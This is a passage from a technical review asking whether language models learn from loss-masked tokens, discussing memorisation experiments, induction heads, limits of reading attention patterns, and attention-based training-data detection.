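The Reddit experiment includes a similar comparison, between models trained without the toxic sentences and models trained with a loss mask on them. On new Reddit posts without toxic content, their perplexities were 17.19 and 17.14, which is no real difference given the variation between runs. This result doesn't count against the idea that models use masked sentences as context, because the test posts contained no toxic sentences for them to use. An informative test would measure the loss on harmless replies that follow toxic posts.

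### Small samples, overfitting and habits from pretraining

Three other explanations could account for parts of this evidence, and they threaten different experiments.

Small samples are mainly a problem for the watermark result. Each of its two success rates comes from 100 texts and, as far as Kosireddy and Lucas report, one model. The other studies repeated more of their training, although the GPT-OSS-20B result with visible codes comes from a single run with 64 canaries. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that result, because the difference is very large and the other models show a similar one.

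Schwarzschild and colleagues found that memorisation depends heavily on details that most studies do not control. With redacted codes and eight appearances of each canary, GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure of 3.68 when all eight came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 when they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate (the size of the training steps) decreased over time, early canaries had the higher exposure, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones. Adding other canaries that appeared more often could also raise exposure, from 4.11 to 6.99 for codes that appeared only once in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's training. The percentages from the Enron emails may therefore hold only for that set-up.

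Overfitting occurred in the Enron experiments, as Kosireddy and Lucas acknowledge. A model that writes a stranger's signature in response to a blank prompt has trained too long on those emails. This partly weakens the watermark result, since an overfitted model may write the watermark whatever the prompt is. But an overfitted model can still use masked text. If it has memorised that one phrase leads to one sentence, writing the sentence at the right time still depends on the phrase. Overfitting does make it uncertain whether the model would use masked text in less repetitive emails. The masked model's advantage was already present after one epoch, though, when the unmasked model produced signatures from a blank prompt only 15% of the time.

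Memorisation can't explain the results with swapped codes, because the models hadn't seen the new codes in training. It can't explain the results with wrong words either, because Yuan and colleagues measured the loss on text outside the training data.

Habits from pretraining are the most serious concern for the swapped codes, because language models learn to copy from ordinary text. They matter much less for the invented authors and the watermark, where the connection between the masked tokens and what follows did not exist before fine-tuning. Pretraining still helped there, because GPT-2 already had good vectors for the three common words in the phrase and heads that could pass them on. Masked training only had to connect them with a new sentence. A name or code made of tokens new to the model might be harder to learn from. Yuan and colleagues avoided the influence of pretraining by training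 GPT-2 and SmolLM2 from scratch.

The swap experiments show that models use masked tokens, but not whether they learned to do so under a mask. The watermark and invented-author experiments involve connections learned under a mask, but they don't include a swap. To combine the two, a researcher could insert one of two made-up project names into each of 200 emails, mask the loss on the name, and end every email about the first project with one sentence and every email about the second with another. After fine-tuning, swapping the project names in an otherwise identical email should swap the closing sentences. The swap would make no difference if the model merely tended to write one of the sentences everywhere, and pretraining could not have taught it which sentence belongs to which name. Repeating the experiment with five or ten random seeds would take little compute on a model the size of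 GPT-2.

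## Whether results from small transformers hold for large ones

Training a model ten times with a loss mask and ten times without one is practical only if the model is small. The smallest transformers that researchers study have one or two layers, sometimes with a single head in each, and are usually trained on artificial sequences. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, is near the upper limit of what counts as small here. Barbero and colleagues needed up to 24 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, to train a model of about that size on 5 billion tokens, so twenty such runs would take at most 20 days on one chip. A person can also look at all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128.

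A finding about small transformers may not hold for large ones. Even among small transformers, attention patterns explain some models almost completely and others hardly at all.

### Induction heads

The best case for reading attention patterns is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. After a sequence of the form A B ... A, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. If a loss-masked signature contains "Anna Reed" and a later message mentions "Anna", a two-layer model can use this mechanism to supply "Reed".

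1. In the first layer, a head at "Reed" attends to the previous token and copies "Anna" into the residual stream there.
2. In the second layer, the query at the later "Anna" matches the key at "Reed", because that key now contains the information that the previous token was "Anna". The induction head gives most of its weight to "Reed".
3. The head copies "Reed" to the position of the later "Anna", which raises the logit of "Reed" as the next token.

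The large weight on "Reed" correctly shows what the induction head copies. But the prediction also depends on the "Anna" in the signature, which the head gives little weight. If the signature were "Mark Reed", the key would no longer match and the attention to "Reed" would fall. A map of the second layer's attention alone would therefore not show the first name's role.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context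 learning came from induction heads.

They also followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same window. One-layer models developed neither. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

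$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. This does the work of the first step without a first layer, and with it one-layer models acquired in-context learning as well. An ordinary one-layer model is therefore too small for a fair test of whether a loss-masked name can work as a cue.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal version of the task in a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and observed that only three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. If real text behaves similarly,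 a small model trained briefly on long email threads might not have formed induction heads yet. Finding that it doesn't use a masked signature would then be weak evidence about what happens in a longer training run.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models, but describe their evidence as correlational. Other mechanisms that depend on two layers might form during the same period of training as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, and had only about 15 snapshots from training for the large ones.

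*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models by setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero while the models predicted artificial sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. It may have had another way to do part of the task, or the test used to identify induction heads may have missed some.

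Attention patterns also match copying less closely in large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching word in another language, for example from a French sentence back to its English version. In repeated random text, it scored 0.85 for attending to the right token but only 0.20 for copying it. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further. The head's attention pattern is easy to read, but it doesn't show what those layers do with the word.

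Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a different mechanism. An earlier head at the second "Anna" attends to the first one and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. The induction head's attention pattern is the same in both mechanisms, but blocking attention from "Reed" to the "Anna" before it would break only the ordinary one. Someone who blocks the same connections in GPT-2 as in a two-layer model could therefore wrongly conclude that GPT-2 doesn't use the name.

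### Blocking one token's path

Olsson and colleagues studied models trained to predict ordinary text, with the loss computed on all of it. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed the loss only on the answer, in effect applying a loss mask to the whole input. Each input contains a number followed by two letters, along with other numbers that don't affect the answer. The letter a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8, so the answer to "23 a b" is 29. The training data included 14 of the 16 possible pairs of letters, and the other two, "c d" and "d c", appeared only in the test.

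GPT-2 models that started training with small random weights learned to solve the new pairs, but models that started with larger weights could do well on the familiar pairs and still fail on the new ones. To solve a new pair reliably, a model has to use the number and both letters, which were always masked from the loss.

To see how the models differed internally, Zhang and colleagues blocked the paths from the second letter in a two-layer, single-head transformer. They set the attention weights on that letter to zero after the softmax, so the weights on other tokens didn't change. If a model applies one letter at a time, "23 a", "27 b", "30 c" and "36 d" should produce similar outputs once the second letter is blocked, because each gives 28. The outputs were similar in models that solved new pairs but mostly not in models that handled only familiar pairs, which suggests that the latter had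 memorised what each pair of letters does as a unit.

The block separated two kinds of model that both answer familiar questions correctly. This result is weaker evidence about how the models normally compute their answers, because an input with a missing letter is unlike anything in training. Still, the models differed as the two explanations predict.

This study also shows that the scale of a model's initial weights, and not only its size, can keep a result from generalising. Two models with the same architecture and data used the masked tokens differently because their initial weights differed in scale. Some of the behaviour did carry over to a larger model. Zhang and colleagues trained models to add numbers up to 999, leaving out sums in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. Small initial weights or a strong penalty on large weights generally helped both the two-layer model and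 GPT-2 solve the missing sums. However, they ran the blocking experiment only on the two-layer model.

### Many attention patterns for one task

The best argument against reading attention patterns comes from models trained on bracket sequences. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer, single-head models on bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets up to a maximum depth, in this case four. The sequences used two types of bracket and had fewer than 28 tokens. The obvious way to choose a closing bracket is to attend to the innermost bracket that is still open. All the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time, but most did not attend in this way.

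Their attention also varied greatly between training runs. Wen and colleagues trained each kind of model from 40 random starting points and compared the attention patterns on one sequence by adding up the squared differences between weights. The average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

Their theory explains how this is possible. It covers two-layer models whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, and it assumes that the model predicts as well as possible, as measured by squared error, at every sequence length. A bracket pair that has already closed is irrelevant to what comes next, so the two contributions to the second layer's output have to cancel:

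$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0 .$$

Here $s$ is a bracket's attention score, and $v$ is its value vector after subtracting the mean of its coordinates. Suppose a closed pair has weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and value vectors of (3, −3) and (−2, 2). The contributions are (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), which cancel, so the pair adds nothing even though it receives half of the head's attention.

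Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every token the same weight. The cancelling leaves a mixture of the brackets still open, each marked with its depth, and a large enough feed-forward network can read the innermost one from it. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models with attention weights fixed to be equal, which reached over 99% accuracy.

The exact condition depends on details that GPT-2 doesn't share. Their architecture normalises the output of attention before adding it to the residual stream, so it makes no difference if a closed pair shrinks all the other contributions equally. The construction with equal weights also needs a six-layer feed-forward network, whereas each of GPT-2's has two layers. They also prove a looser version, in which the contributions nearly cancel, for sequences of limited length and models that are only nearly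 optimal.

Wen and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large random transformer can very probably be made to approximate any given smaller one by setting some of the larger one's weights to zero. Two transformers that compute different functions can therefore be identical in any one weight matrix. This means no general method can determine a model's function from a single matrix, though ordinary training may never produce such a pair.

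These results seem to conflict with the bracket model of Sharma and colleagues, whose second-layer head put about 98% of its attention on the matching bracket. The difference may come from the number of bracket types, since that model had to handle many. With two types and four levels, there are only 30 possible combinations of open brackets (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), which a feed-forward network could perhaps tell apart in a mixture. With many types, attending to the right bracket may be much easier to learn. If this guess is right, a task can be too simple to show what attention does in harder ones.

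Wen and colleagues claim only that training often produces attention patterns that aren't interpretable, not that it always does. Their result also doesn't undermine blocking experiments, which test one trained model and don't assume that other models solve the task in the same way. But the variation between runs is another reason to fine-tune the masked and unmasked models from the same GPT-2. If they started from different random weights, those weights could account for most of the difference in attention.

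### More routes, more heads and other kinds of layer

Every extra layer gives content more routes through other tokens. If a route is defined by the position the content has reached after each layer, a signature token 100 positions before the prediction has 101 routes in a two-layer model and about 470 trillion in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Counting the choice of head at each step would add more. Most of these routes carry almost nothing, but there are too many to inspect individually.

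Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on what all these routes can carry together. With $x_j^{(0)}$ for the vector at position $j$ before the first layer and $x_i^{(L)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after the last,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes}} \bar a^{(L)} \bar a^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)} .$$

Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus a constant if the content stays at the same position. $C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a difference. The sum resembles attention rollout, but it gives an upper bound on the effect of a small change, not an estimate, and $C^L$ can make that bound very loose in a deep model.

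The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed to keep the formula simple. This leaves out how "Anna" affects the output in an induction head, where the name changes a key and therefore a weight. We therefore can't conclude from a low value of this sum that a masked name has little influence.

Large models have more heads, so redundancy is more likely and removing one head at a time is even less reliable. A search for special heads also produces more false positives. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag about 800 heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model, compared with seven in GPT-2 small.

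Attention sinks affect a larger share of heads in bigger models, so an average over all heads is weaker evidence about a masked signature. But the number of heads worth inspecting also grows. In Llama 3.1, about 550 heads in the smallest model give the first token less than 80% of their attention, compared with about 3,500 in the largest.

A small model trained from scratch on single emails may have no attention sink, and could give the signature attention that a larger model would give the first token. The loss mask would then not be the cause of the difference in raw attention shares.

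Some newer models don't have attention weights in every layer. In Kimi Linear, which Ramesh studied, 20 of the 27 attention layers keep a recurrent matrix instead. Multiplying out its updates gives the part that token $j$ leaves at position $t$, where $b_j$ is what the token added and each $A$ is the fading and overwriting at a later token:

$$b_j\, A_{j+1} A_{j+2} \cdots A_t .$$

This is a matrix, not a share between 0 and 1, and its effect on the output can be positive or negative. A complete set of attention maps would cover about a quarter of the layers that move content between tokens. Swapping the signature works in any of these architectures because it needs only the input and the output probabilities.

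### What attention patterns predict in larger models

Attention patterns contain information about the behaviour of larger models. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They treated each head's attention weights on 256 tokens of Java code as a picture and trained an image model, AP-MAE, to fill in the half that was hidden. They then used AP-MAE's internal vectors to sort each head's patterns into types.

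A separate classifier received only the type of pattern in each head and predicted whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. StarCoder2 was correct in half of the examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the task. It did best when the task was to predict where a line of code ends, and was only slightly better than guessing for variable names and text strings.

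Similar attention patterns occur across model sizes. The version of AP-MAE trained on the 3-billion-parameter model reconstructed patterns from the 15-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.0095, compared with 0.0076 for the version trained on the larger model itself. This gives some support for comparing models of different sizes, but all three models belong to one family. Heads with similar patterns could also copy different content.

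Katzy and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of the heads that mattered most to the classifier. They tested each change on 1,000 predictions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. In the best case, removing a small number of heads produced a net gain of 271 correct predictions, or 13.6% of the 2,000. A model that is usually right has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose, so the gain in ordinary use could be much smaller. When they removed more heads, often a few hundred, every correct prediction became wrong. They suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that the collapse comes when the last one fails, but they say this needs more research.

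These results don't show whether StarCoder2 used a particular piece of code. AP-MAE groups patterns of the same general shape even when the bright lines fall on different tokens, so the classifier has no information about which tokens received the attention. Swapping a loss-masked comment with an ordinary line of code could leave the pattern's type unchanged.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention for a different purpose, to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. It trains a classifier on texts labelled as training data or not. The classifier's inputs measure either how attention changes from layer to layer, or how it responds when the researchers drop tokens, replace tokens or add an unrelated passage at the start. The table compares the version that changes the text with a simpler method based on perplexity, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia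 model. Scores are AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Texts | Attention | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text (32 tokens) | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| MIMIR benchmark, Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| MIMIR benchmark, general web pages | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| MIMIR benchmark, medical papers | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| MIMIR benchmark, GitHub code | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Attention did better than perplexity on every set, but the size of its advantage is hard to interpret. Perplexity did equally well on both Wikipedia sets, while the attention score fell from 0.98 on one to 0.73 on the other. Short texts were easier for the attention method, which may explain part of the gap. A classifier trained on labelled examples can also learn any other difference between the two groups, such as their topics or dates, and its score would count this as detecting memorisation.

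It is also unclear why the method works. Zaree and colleagues expect changes to a text to disturb attention more if the model trained on that text, and their measurements on one model support this. But elsewhere they describe attention as more stable on training texts than on other texts. The classifier can succeed in either case because it learns from the labels whether more or less disturbance indicates a training text.

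A method like this might detect that the email assistant's training data included a loss-masked signature. But Zaree and colleagues did not test masked text, and a loss mask could weaken the signal if the signal comes from learning to predict the text. Even a clear detection would show only that training on the signature left a trace in the parameters. The model could still write the same reply whichever signature appears in the email.

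### Explaining a weight by its features

Anthropic published work in 2025 that explains attention through interactions between features, which are directions in a model's vectors that represent recognisable properties. This approach suits large models because researchers can use it to explain why a head attends to a token, even if nobody has named the head's overall function. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

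The arithmetic follows from the attention score. Suppose the vectors entering a head at positions $i$ and $j$ are sums of feature directions $u_a$ and $u_b$, with strengths $f_a(i)$ and $f_b(j)$. Leaving out any constants in the queries and keys, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^\top W_Q W_K^\top u_b .$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose the assistant has just written "Hi", and a feature for "a name comes next" has strength 2 there. At "Anna" in the signature, a feature for "first name" has strength 1.5 and one for "inside a signature" has strength 1. If the matrices give these pairs factors of 0.8 and −0.4 after scaling, the contributions are 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 and 2 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.8. Their sum, the score, is 1.6. The head attends to "Anna" because it is a name, and would attend more if it were not in a signature.

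This could show effects of a loss mask that the attention weight alone can't. If fine-tuning with the mask changed the second factor from 0 to −0.4 and fine-tuning without it did not, the masked model would have learned to attend less to names in signatures specifically. Two models could also have the same score for different reasons, for instance if a stronger name feature in one offset the negative term.

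The decomposition is incomplete because a sparse autoencoder leaves part of each vector unexplained, and that part also contributes to the score. The weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so fully explaining why "Anna" gets 0.6 requires explaining why the rest get less. Katzy and colleagues add that circuits found with detailed methods like this take a lot of work to construct and often don't generalise to other tasks or models. The score also explains only where the head attends, not what it copies.
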